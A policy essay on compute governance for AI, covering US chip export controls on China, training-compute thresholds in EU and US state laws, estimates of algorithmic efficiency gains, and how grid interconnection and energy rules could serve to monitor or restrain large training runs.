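Critics of the controls argue that they speed up the development of Chinese chips. A company that cannot rely on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can then spend the revenue on better products. Software matters as much as revenue, because most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips, and rewriting them for another maker's takes time and skilled engineers. Few would make the effort if Nvidia's chips were freely available, but once DeepSeek has done the work and published its code, other companies can use Huawei's chips more easily.

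Jensen Huang also argues that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. If Chinese developers stayed dependent on Nvidia, Washington would keep the power to cut them off later. Huang is not neutral, since Nvidia would also earn more. The United States would also have to supply China with chips now to preserve a threat it might never use, which is awkward for anyone who wants to hold China back.

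Supporters of the controls reply that China had decided to replace foreign chips long before 2022. Its government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and the Made in China 2025 plan followed a year later. Supporters also argue that Huawei is limited by how many chips it can make, not by demand. Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories have to expose some layers of a chip several times with older equipment, which is slower and produces more defects. Controls on memory cause a second shortage, and more orders do not fix either problem quickly.

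Suppose Chinese companies want five units of compute a year and Huawei can make only one. They get one unit if the United States bans Nvidia's sales, and four if it lets Nvidia sell three. Huawei sells everything it makes in both cases, and Nvidia would take customers from it only after selling more than four units. As long as Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, sales of American chips add to China's compute and do little to hold Huawei back.

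Epoch AI's finding that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia fits this account. But the example leaves out investment. A new factory takes years to build, and investors want to know whether customers will still need its chips when it opens. Even if Huawei can sell every chip today, a believable American promise of free trade might make investors hesitate, while a believable permanent ban would encourage them.

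By this reasoning, American policy since 2022 has given China some of the benefits of both approaches. The repeated bans were a reason for Chinese companies not to rely on Nvidia, but these companies could still use the H800, the H200 and rented chips in the meantime. After so many reversals, a promise to keep selling would probably not persuade Chinese officials to stop funding Huawei. That weakens the case for relaxing the controls now, even if they sped up the switch to Chinese chips at first.

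Over a longer period, the controls on chipmaking equipment probably matter more than those on finished chips. Blocking a shipment of H200s deprives China of only those chips, while blocking a lithography machine deprives it of every chip a factory could have made with it. If Chinese engineers learn to build such machines, Huawei could expand production and the United States would lose much of its power to withhold compute from China. ASML took decades to develop its machines, with help from suppliers in several countries. Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that the technology works, but China has to replace many of those suppliers.

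## How better methods weaken limits on compute

Export controls limit how many chips a developer can obtain. Governments can also write rules that apply only to training runs above a certain size. Both kinds of limit weaken as methods improve, because a developer can then do more with the same number of operations.

### The thresholds now in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. So far legislators have used thresholds only to impose duties. The EU's AI Act has two, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A developer whose model took at least 10²³ FLOP to train must keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. At 10²⁵ FLOP the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report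 serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

American states have adopted a higher threshold from President Biden's revoked executive order. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies* explains. Its main duties, publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents, apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The compute total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning and modification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

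New York adopted the same criteria in the final version of its RAISE Act. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that closely resembles the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law also requires independent audits. Most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini.

These laws cover few models. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI's database listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because the leading laboratories no longer disclose enough for outsiders to estimate the compute used for every model. Regulators rely on figures that developers report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the EU, the United States and the UK has set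 up an independent technical means of checking them.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Its main training stage used slightly less compute than the EU's upper threshold and about a tenth of California's, yet DeepSeek considers the model only months behind its American rivals. Later training stages may have pushed the total above the EU threshold, and the EU's AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below that threshold. California's legislators considered a weaker version of this power but dropped it.

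### More developers reach a fixed ability, and the leaders go further

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out what happens when training becomes more efficient. A developer invests $i$ dollars, which buys a compute budget of $b$ operations, and the budget yields a model with performance $p$:

$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))$$

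The function $f_h$ improves as chips get cheaper, and $f_a$ improves as methods get better. Together, these changes cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

As methods improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance each year, so the developers who spend most reach levels nobody has reached before (the performance effect). A small developer can therefore match the leader's past performance while remaining behind the leader.

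A limit on operations stops the developer from benefiting from cheaper chips but not from better methods. Suppose that methods become $r$ times more efficient each year, and that a developer has $1/g$ of the compute behind today's best model. If its compute never grows, it will match that model after

$$t = \frac{\ln g}{\ln r} \text{ years}$$

With a tenth of the compute and a threefold yearly gain, this takes about 2.1 years. With a sixtyfold gain, it takes about seven months. Published estimates cover that whole range:

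| Yearly gain from better methods | With a tenth of the compute | With a hundredth | With 10²⁴ FLOP, to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

The last column uses the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If methods kept improving, a developer who obeyed the treaty could match Grok 4 within a few years, which is why the draft treaty restricts research.

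A developer limited by money rather than law would catch up sooner. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by a threefold yearly gain from methods gives 4.5-fold a year, which shortens the wait for a developer with a tenth of the budget from 25 months to 18.

The leader also advances in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued alongside a threefold annual gain from methods, the leader's effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year. After 2.1 years the follower would match today's best model, but the leader would be about 290 times ahead in effective compute, compared with ten times today. This may now overstate the leader's advantage, because as of mid-2026 the largest publicly known training run was still Grok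 4's, from a year earlier.

A lead in model performance matters less in applications that have a performance ceiling, and Pilz and colleagues point out that many do. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing and latecomers catch up. Where models compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small lead may bring most of the reward.

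By the same reasoning, governments should have some warning of dangerous capabilities. The largest spenders will probably discover such a capability first, so officials who oversee only those companies can learn of it before others have it. They can use that time to prepare, for example by having the stronger models find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Developers with a tenth of the compute would catch up in two years or in only seven months, depending on which of the table's assumptions is used. Even two years might not be enough in fields that favour the attacker, as biotechnology may.

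Regulators therefore have to decide what a threshold is for before they can update it. A threshold meant to identify the leading developers has to rise as those developers build larger models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's upper threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. A threshold meant to keep a particular ability out of reach has to fall by a factor of three every year, even on the slowest estimate in the table, so one threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

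### Where the estimates of 3 to 60 come from

Barnett's *The Closing Window* takes the range from three works. These works measure different things, and the differences matter more for policy than the exact numbers.

The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year that is usually rounded to three. The margin of error ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly sixfold to twofold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and not the later training that produces reasoning models.

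*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates, with halving times of six to eight months, although one is for the cost of running models rather than training them.

The high figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, then traced how the smallest amount of training compute needed to reach each score had fallen over time. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights he chose himself, was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

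One score level greatly raises that average. Scher's rates range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and the highest cannot describe a lasting trend. Leaving out the score level with that rate and keeping his other weights lowers the average to about 25-fold. Scher does not believe the original average either, and his overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

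He checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one came seven and a half months later and beat the older with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold yearly gain in training efficiency. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it uses more compute to run even though it is smaller. Some of the compute saved in training was therefore shifted to inference.

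A critic commenting on the article thought the result depended on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods and were therefore easy to overtake. Scher removed two such models, and the median did not change. The critic conceded the point but still thought the estimates were too high, because newer developers tune their models for benchmarks. Both agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

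This is catch-up progress, which means reaching a level that someone else has already reached. Followers know that the goal is attainable and can often train on the outputs of the model they are chasing. Scher distinguishes catch-up from progress at the frontier, which is how far better methods would take the leader if its compute stayed the same. The catch-up rate is what matters for a government worried about small groups. It would mislead a government considering a limit on everyone, because if nobody could train a stronger model, followers would have none to copy and catch-up would presumably slow down.

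Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the third of Barnett's sources, falls in between. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It draws partly on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. That paper's main method gave sixfold, and its two alternatives gave tenfold and twentyfold.

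Epoch AI also doubts that algorithms explain most of the gain. Its essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the newer model's methods would have to be a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI thinks that much of the improvement came from better training data, including text written by other models. If so, part of what weakens limits on compute is data that developers buy, make or copy, rather than public methods.

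### Why small developers gain less

The usual estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 and tried to identify the innovations responsible.

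The researchers trained small models, changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Combined, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, well short of the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate results, because the improvements partly overlapped. The researchers estimated from other studies that untested innovations added less than another tenfold. For small training runs, they could account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain.

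Most of the difference seems to come from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The main one was the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP the transformer was about 6 times as efficient, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP about 26 times. The other was the change from an early formula for dividing compute between model size and data to the Chinchilla scaling laws. By extending these trends to about 10²³ FLOP, which is in line with the average trend among notable models but well below the largest runs of 2023, the researchers reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to the transformer contributed 352-fold and the new formula 3.7-fold. Because the gains multiply, their share has to be worked out on a logarithmic scale:

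$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln(3{,}360)} \approx 0.88$$

These two changes therefore make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. Everything else added up to a factor of about 2.6.

Both innovations were public, but the developers with the most compute benefited most from them. If later innovations follow the same pattern, the access effect is weaker than Pilz and colleagues' simple model implies.

The gap is much smaller for the developers who concern regulators. The 100-fold and 22,000-fold figures come from tiny experiments and from training runs at least 100,000 times larger, and these developers are much closer to the frontier than that. Between the two measurements, the transformer's advantage grew by about 2.6 times for each tenfold increase in compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore have gained 2.6 times less from the change, a handicap that still leaves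 it with most of the benefit.

The reconstruction also extrapolates a long way, from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, to runs of 10²³. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the strength of the pattern might change with scale. The study also leaves out reasoning training and most improvements in data. It provides good evidence that scale matters but much weaker evidence of how much it matters.

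### Finding a method takes less compute than using it

If better methods help most at large scale, limiting compute should slow progress in two ways, by keeping runs small and by reducing the benefit of each innovation. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* seems to be evidence against this. It lists 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimates the compute used for the paper that introduced each one.

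Many of the innovations needed very little compute to develop. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which a single H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could do in a day and a half. A quarter of the innovations used almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without training a full model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training data structures among processors, was developed on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

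Researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Barnett concludes that such caps alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

There are several reasons to treat this as an upper limit on what people could do with so few chips. The study counts only the experiments that researchers published. It leaves out the failed attempts that came before, and often the larger tests that later showed an idea would work in a frontier model. Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s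 and 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cap that would have barely slowed research in the past might slow it more by then. But researchers limited to few chips would waste less compute and might look for ideas that suit small machines.

The two studies are mostly compatible, because Barnett measures the compute needed to discover a method and Gundlach and colleagues measure the compute needed to benefit from it. The transformer, for example, took little compute to invent, but developers who trained very large models benefited from it most. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, while Gundlach and colleagues find that a couple of them mattered far more than the rest.

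This suggests that a rival state under chip export controls can keep up with new methods, by reading about them or inventing them, but will gain less from them than a developer with more chips. A worldwide cap on compute would similarly limit what everyone gains from new methods. People would keep discovering them, but AI capabilities under the cap would improve more slowly than historical rates suggest. The discoveries would still accumulate, and anyone who broke the cap, or any government that lifted it, could apply them all at once on large clusters.

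The studies disagree about how much progress would continue at a fixed level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing budgets, rather than a steady flow of new ideas, may explain most of the measured gains. Taken literally, that means progress would nearly stop if budgets stopped growing. Epoch AI reports that models improved over the year before its essay although training compute barely grew, which counts against that literal reading. It credits better data for the improvement. A government that capped training compute should therefore expect progress to slow but not stop.

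### Compute after training, and training in many places

Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of what a model can do, because developers can use more computation at inference instead of a larger training run. Training is a one-time expense, but extra inference adds to the expense of every answer, so this approach suits somebody who wants a few very good answers better than a company serving millions of users. Whether this reassures a government depends on how much those few answers cost. Scher argues that one task usually costs little even for a malicious group, and that what matters is whether a model can do the task at all. His critic replied that cost still matters for the most valuable tasks of the day. Barnett adds that if dangerous results require a lot of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and a government that already monitors those clusters could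 watch for such use.

Spreading training across sites makes the computation harder to observe, although it does not change a developer's duties under the EU or Californian rules, which count the total operations behind a model wherever they took place. A regime that relies on finding and inspecting large clusters, such as the proposed treaty, assumes that nobody can train a dangerous model on many small ones. If that assumption failed, governments could lower the size threshold for monitoring, but they would then have to inspect many more owners, most of them doing nothing of concern.

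### The case against thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects to the whole approach. According to Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that risk does not rise steadily with compute, and that thresholds ignore everything that happens after training. Governor Newsom made a similar complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill. He said that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous.

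Evidence since then partly supports them. Of the three models known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built and Grok 4 scores 2.51. GPT-5 scores 2.65, although Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with about a fifth of Grok 4's compute. So the most capable of these models used roughly the threshold amount of compute, and the least capable used far more. OpenAI's o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, also outscores GPT-4.5.

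Defenders of thresholds mostly accept the criticism but disagree about its implications. Pistillo and colleagues consider thresholds a practical tool for regulators but also want capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues propose ways to define, measure and update the EU's threshold, and acknowledge that enforcing rules at inference is an open problem. Both groups use compute to decide whom to examine rather than to measure danger.

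A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers a law covers. It is easy to apply, and a developer can calculate the size of a training run before it begins, whereas nobody can test a model before it exists. By the reasoning in *The Closing Window*, a threshold will do little to restrain anybody unless it is low enough to cover every model that could be dangerous. But a law that requires only a safety framework and incident reports doesn't need such a precise threshold. If the threshold misses one of OpenAI's models, the company still has to comply because GPT-4.5 exceeded it.

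A sharp cutoff gives companies an incentive to stay below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies might keep their models just below 10²⁶ FLOP or arrange their business to stay under the revenue limit. The EU's power to designate individual models reduces this incentive but makes the law less predictable.

Proposals in Congress now put more weight on testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were under discussion in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The regulator would still need a way to decide which models to evaluate first.

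### Which losses governments could reverse

A government may decide to do nothing for now and restrain AI later if the danger becomes clear. Barnett asks whether it would still be able to. He identifies 15 developments that could take the option away, and rates how hard each would be to undo:

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Developers learn to defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips | Methods keep improving |
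| AI companies gain political influence | Governments lose track of new chip production | New approaches or inference scaling make training limits obsolete |
| States refuse international inspection | Training across many sites becomes practical | Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Nobody is willing to enforce the rules | Restrictions on research fail | Somebody releases such a model |
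| | Society comes to depend on advanced AI | Somebody releases a model that can sustain itself without people |
| | Alliances shift or major powers go to war | |

Most obstacles in the reversible column are political, while those in the last column are knowledge and software. A new president can accept inspections that the previous one refused. With great political effort, governments could in principle search for missing chips, but nobody can make researchers forget how to train a model with less compute.

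The ratings are the judgement of one researcher, who works at an institute that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Some are also debatable. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a government cannot take back a better method but can remove part of its benefit by denying developers the large clusters on which it works best. The effects of continued progress in methods would then be easier to reverse than Barnett's table implies, as long as the government still knew where the chips were.

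Barnett also argues for acting early because there will be no clear signal of when it is too late. Nobody knows in advance how much compute a dangerous model will take, so nobody can say when methods will have improved enough to bring one within reach of an unmonitored cluster. Rather than waiting for better evidence, he recommends measures that impose little burden now and would not slow anyone down, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report capabilities. But his reasoning justifies precaution at any date, and it gives a government no way to tell how much precaution is enough.

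The longer governments wait, the lower a compute limit must be to keep the same abilities out of reach, and they can estimate how much lower. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²³ after about two years and to 10²² after about four. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 with less than 10²³ operations. A limit that would affect a few AI companies today would by then cover ordinary scientific work, and inspectors would have to check university laboratories as well as data centres.

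## Energy: grid connections and power supply

A developer with chips still needs electricity to run them, and in parts of the United States it can wait years for a grid connection. Energy therefore looks like another place where a government could intervene, but this would work only if somebody had the authority to refuse the power and the refusal stopped the computing.

### The power a large cluster needs

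Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s comes to 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of its server. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Network switches and storage might add 10%, and cooling and electrical losses another 20%. Both percentages are assumptions, and an efficient site in a cool climate would need less.

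| | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and its share of the server | 1.25 kW | 1.81 kW |
| With networking and storage (× 1.1) | 1.38 kW | 1.99 kW |
| With cooling and losses (× 1.2) | 1.65 kW | 2.38 kW |
| 100,000 chips | 165 MW | 238 MW |

A utility has to plan for this maximum. If the Blackwell cluster averaged 80% of it, the site would use about 1.7 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 160,000 American homes.

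A Blackwell chip performs about two and a half times as many operations per second as an H100 while drawing 1.4 times the power, so each operation takes a little over half as much electricity. The same cap on megawatts would therefore allow more computation with each generation of chips, even if methods stopped improving.

### From application to connection

Interconnection is the process by which a large electricity user or a power plant gets the permission and equipment it needs to join the grid. A data-centre developer starts by asking the local utility for a set number of megawatts at a given site by a given date. Some developers ask several utilities to supply the same project but build it at only one site, so planners cannot tell how much of the requested power will be needed.

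PJM, the largest American grid operator, covers all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois. It has no queue for large customers and relies on utilities to report the demand they expect. In its 2026 review of those reports, it required utilities to ask large customers whether they had made duplicate requests elsewhere (PJM 2026). It also looks for firm commitments, such as one to build, before it counts a project in the near-term years of its forecast.

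Engineers then study how the new customer would affect the grid. They simulate the hottest days and the sudden loss of a line or power plant to check whether other equipment would overload or voltages would leave their safe range. PJM (2026) projects that its studies will take two years and has proposed cutting this to one. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, believes that operators could study large customers in 60 to 90 days, according to National Law Review's *FERC "Show Cause Orders" Seek to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026). The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, already has a process that gives an answer within 90 days, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

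A quick study helps only if the grid has spare capacity. Otherwise the utility has to install transformers, expand substations or build new lines. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that under PJM's older rules, a data centre that wanted full service would probably have to wait until the necessary upgrades were complete. SPP offers large customers interruptible power while they wait, for up to seven years, which suggests its planners think some upgrades could take that long.

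A developer normally pays for the line to its own site, but upgrades deeper in the network also serve other customers, and grid operators often spread the cost among them. If the data centre never opens, those customers may pay for equipment they don't need. FERC wants large customers to sign agreements guaranteeing a minimum payment, according to the law firm White & Case. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states told FERC its order to PJM still failed to settle who pays for network upgrades.

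Once the equipment is in place, the utility connects the site, often in stages. The region must also have enough power plants to supply it. PJM holds auctions that pay plants to be available in a future year. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that the auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needs for reliability, about as much power as 29 clusters of 100,000 Blackwell chips each would use. Only 525 megawatts of the capacity PJM bought was new.

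New plants also need grid studies before they can connect. The nuclear company Oklo said that missing one PJM study cycle would delay a 750-megawatt project in Virginia by at least 18 months, and FERC rejected its request to rejoin the cycle (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*). Even an operator that wanted to connect data centres quickly might therefore have to wait for others to build the supply.

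### The federal attempt to speed things up

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider asserting authority over how large customers connect to the interstate transmission grid. Under American law, FERC oversees transmission and wholesale sales, while the states regulate sales to final customers and decide where power plants may go. Several states objected that the request went beyond FERC's powers, and many commenters warned that a broad claim of authority would lead to lawsuits.

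FERC took a narrower approach on 18 June 2026, when it told the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large customers or propose better ones. *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the version addressed to PJM, found that the operator's rules appeared unjust and unreasonable because they lacked clear procedures for such customers. It suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts and not sharing a connection with a power plant. The order cites a PJM forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 gigawatts of the growth.

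The operators could ask for extra time, until 16 November, to prepare reforms. Five of them have filed plans (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). Under its plan, PJM would study new customers and new power plants together and demand financial commitments earlier to weed out speculative projects. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that the combined process will slow down both, contrary to what PJM promises. He speaks for large buyers of electricity, who would have to go through that process. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

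The federal proceeding has produced faster timetables and clearer prices for grid connections, but no new authority to refuse to connect a data centre. FERC has not settled how far its authority over these connections extends. When it issued the June orders, it left the Energy Department's original proposal open for possible action later.

### Who can say no

PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to find that PJM could deny service to large customers it could not supply reliably. FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026 because the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any law without this power, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). Consumer advocates had supported the monitor, saying that PJM's review of connection requests was otherwise little more than a rubber stamp. Pennsylvania's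 governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed that PJM had no good way to manage the growth in demand but opposed rationing connections. He preferred getting new power plants built faster and paying data centres to use less electricity at busy times.

PJM then sought weaker authority. In August 2026 it proposed that, from June 2027, it could make early cuts during shortages to the supply of new customers of 50 megawatts or more who did not bring their own new power supply. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, holding that PJM was in effect regulating retail customers, whom federal law leaves to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026). The plan also appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026).

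FERC let PJM keep a registry of large loads, which PJM wants for planning but an AI regulator could also use. PJM's proposed definition of a large load was also meant to stop operators from splitting up a site to stay below 50 megawatts. POWER Magazine reports that, in some configurations, it counted affiliated facilities within a one-mile radius. Distance matters to a grid operator because nearby buildings burden the same lines, but one training run could be split between states. The chip export rule adds up data centres that share a network, however far apart they are.

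Texas avoided this division of authority because most of the state has its own grid, largely outside FERC's control. In 2025 its legislature passed Senate Bill 6, which requires customers of 75 megawatts or more to disclose duplicate requests within the state and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. The grid operator can also order cuts to those connected after 2025 when a shortage forces it to ration power. The law left the detailed connection standards to the state's utility commission. Texas has the authority to be strict with data centres, but it also wants to attract them. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that when the commission adopted connection rules in September 2026, it dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and gave developers more time to meet their deadlines.

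Ireland has gone further. Data centres used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, and by then its grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the national regulator allowed new connections again, with conditions. New data centres must provide generation or storage that can match their demand, on site or nearby, which resembles what PJM wanted. After a transition period, they must also cover 80% of their yearly use with additional renewable power from Ireland. An Irish developer can still build abroad, and a company that trains models for a world market has little reason to insist on a site in Dublin.

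Local governments can use zoning to refuse a data centre, regardless of the grid operator's position. Residents usually object to noise, water use, higher electricity bills or the loss of farmland. In August 2025, the city of St. Charles, Missouri, suspended data-centre applications for a year. The same month, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against bringing Project Blue, a large data-centre project, inside the city limits, and the developer pursued it outside them. A local refusal can permanently block one site but have almost no effect on how many chips a company eventually runs. If enough places refused, developers would run short of good sites, but each refusal also makes the remaining willing towns more attractive.

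### Building beside a power plant

Data centres can shorten the wait through co-location, which means moving next to a power plant and sharing its grid connection. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that developers in PJM came to prefer co-location because connecting in the usual way took so long. In December 2025, FERC found PJM's rules for these sites too unclear and ordered three new kinds of service. It set rates and terms for all three the following June in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) describes.

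Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers* explains what the customer gets in each case:

- With interim service, the site can draw interruptible power until the upgrades for full service are finished.
- With firm contract demand, it reserves a fixed amount from the grid, and PJM has no duty to supply more.
- With non-firm contract demand, it pays for grid service as needed, and PJM need not supply it when the grid has no capacity to spare.

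FERC would not let PJM impose power interruptions on data centres but did let it offer interruptible service, which developers in a hurry may well accept. Those who do give PJM the right to withhold electricity under conditions both sides know in advance. That right would not allow a government to cut off power to a laboratory for skipping a safety test.

The richest developers can also pay for new supply. In October 2026 Google signed a 20-year contract for 890 megawatts of additional output from 11 existing nuclear reactors, according to Gayed. This is enough to power about 370,000 Blackwell chips, but the first of the added output should arrive by 2028 and the last not until the end of 2032.

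### Making power on site

Developers who cannot wait that long mostly turn to natural gas. They install turbines or engines beside the data centre and either run them until the grid connection is ready or stay off the grid permanently, in which case they do not need a grid study.

A gas plant still needs other permissions. Under the Clean Air Act, a large new source of pollution needs a permit before construction, usually from a state or local agency, which sets emission limits and can require equipment to remove nitrogen oxides. Smaller plants qualify for simpler permits. The developer also needs a gas pipeline with spare capacity and, in most places, zoning approval. These requirements give state and local officials another chance to refuse, although the law requires them to consider air quality and land use, not AI.

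xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how this can go. In 2024 the company installed 100,000 H100s in a former appliance factory in about four months. By the calculation above, they would need about 165 megawatts. The local utility could provide only a small part of this at first, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned company that supplies the utility, did not approve 150 megawatts until that November. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines on trailers.

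xAI ran the turbines without air permits, arguing that temporary turbines on site for less than a year were exempt. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs in the spring of 2025. In July the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them. By then the cluster had been running for most of a year, and xAI had used it to train Grok 3, one of the three models known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The delay in getting full grid power cost the company money and caused a bitter local dispute, but it did not prevent the training run.

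Gas equipment may be the nearest thing to a chokepoint in energy. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and their customers wait years for delivery. But a developer can use smaller turbines, piston engines or fuel cells instead, at a higher price. Government restrictions on turbines would also hurt the utilities that need them to supply electricity.

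Disconnecting a data centre from the grid does not necessarily switch it off. On 22 July 2026, data centres drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts from the PJM grid switched to their own generators after a routine network disturbance (PJM, 2026). Backup generators mostly burn diesel, and their permits usually limit how many hours they can run, so they could not easily power a training run for months. They would still give an operator time to save its work or argue with the regulator.

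### What a power meter can reveal

Electricity may be more useful for monitoring AI development than for stopping it. Utilities already measure every customer's usage for billing, so the owner of a large site would struggle to hide a 200-megawatt load from its utility.

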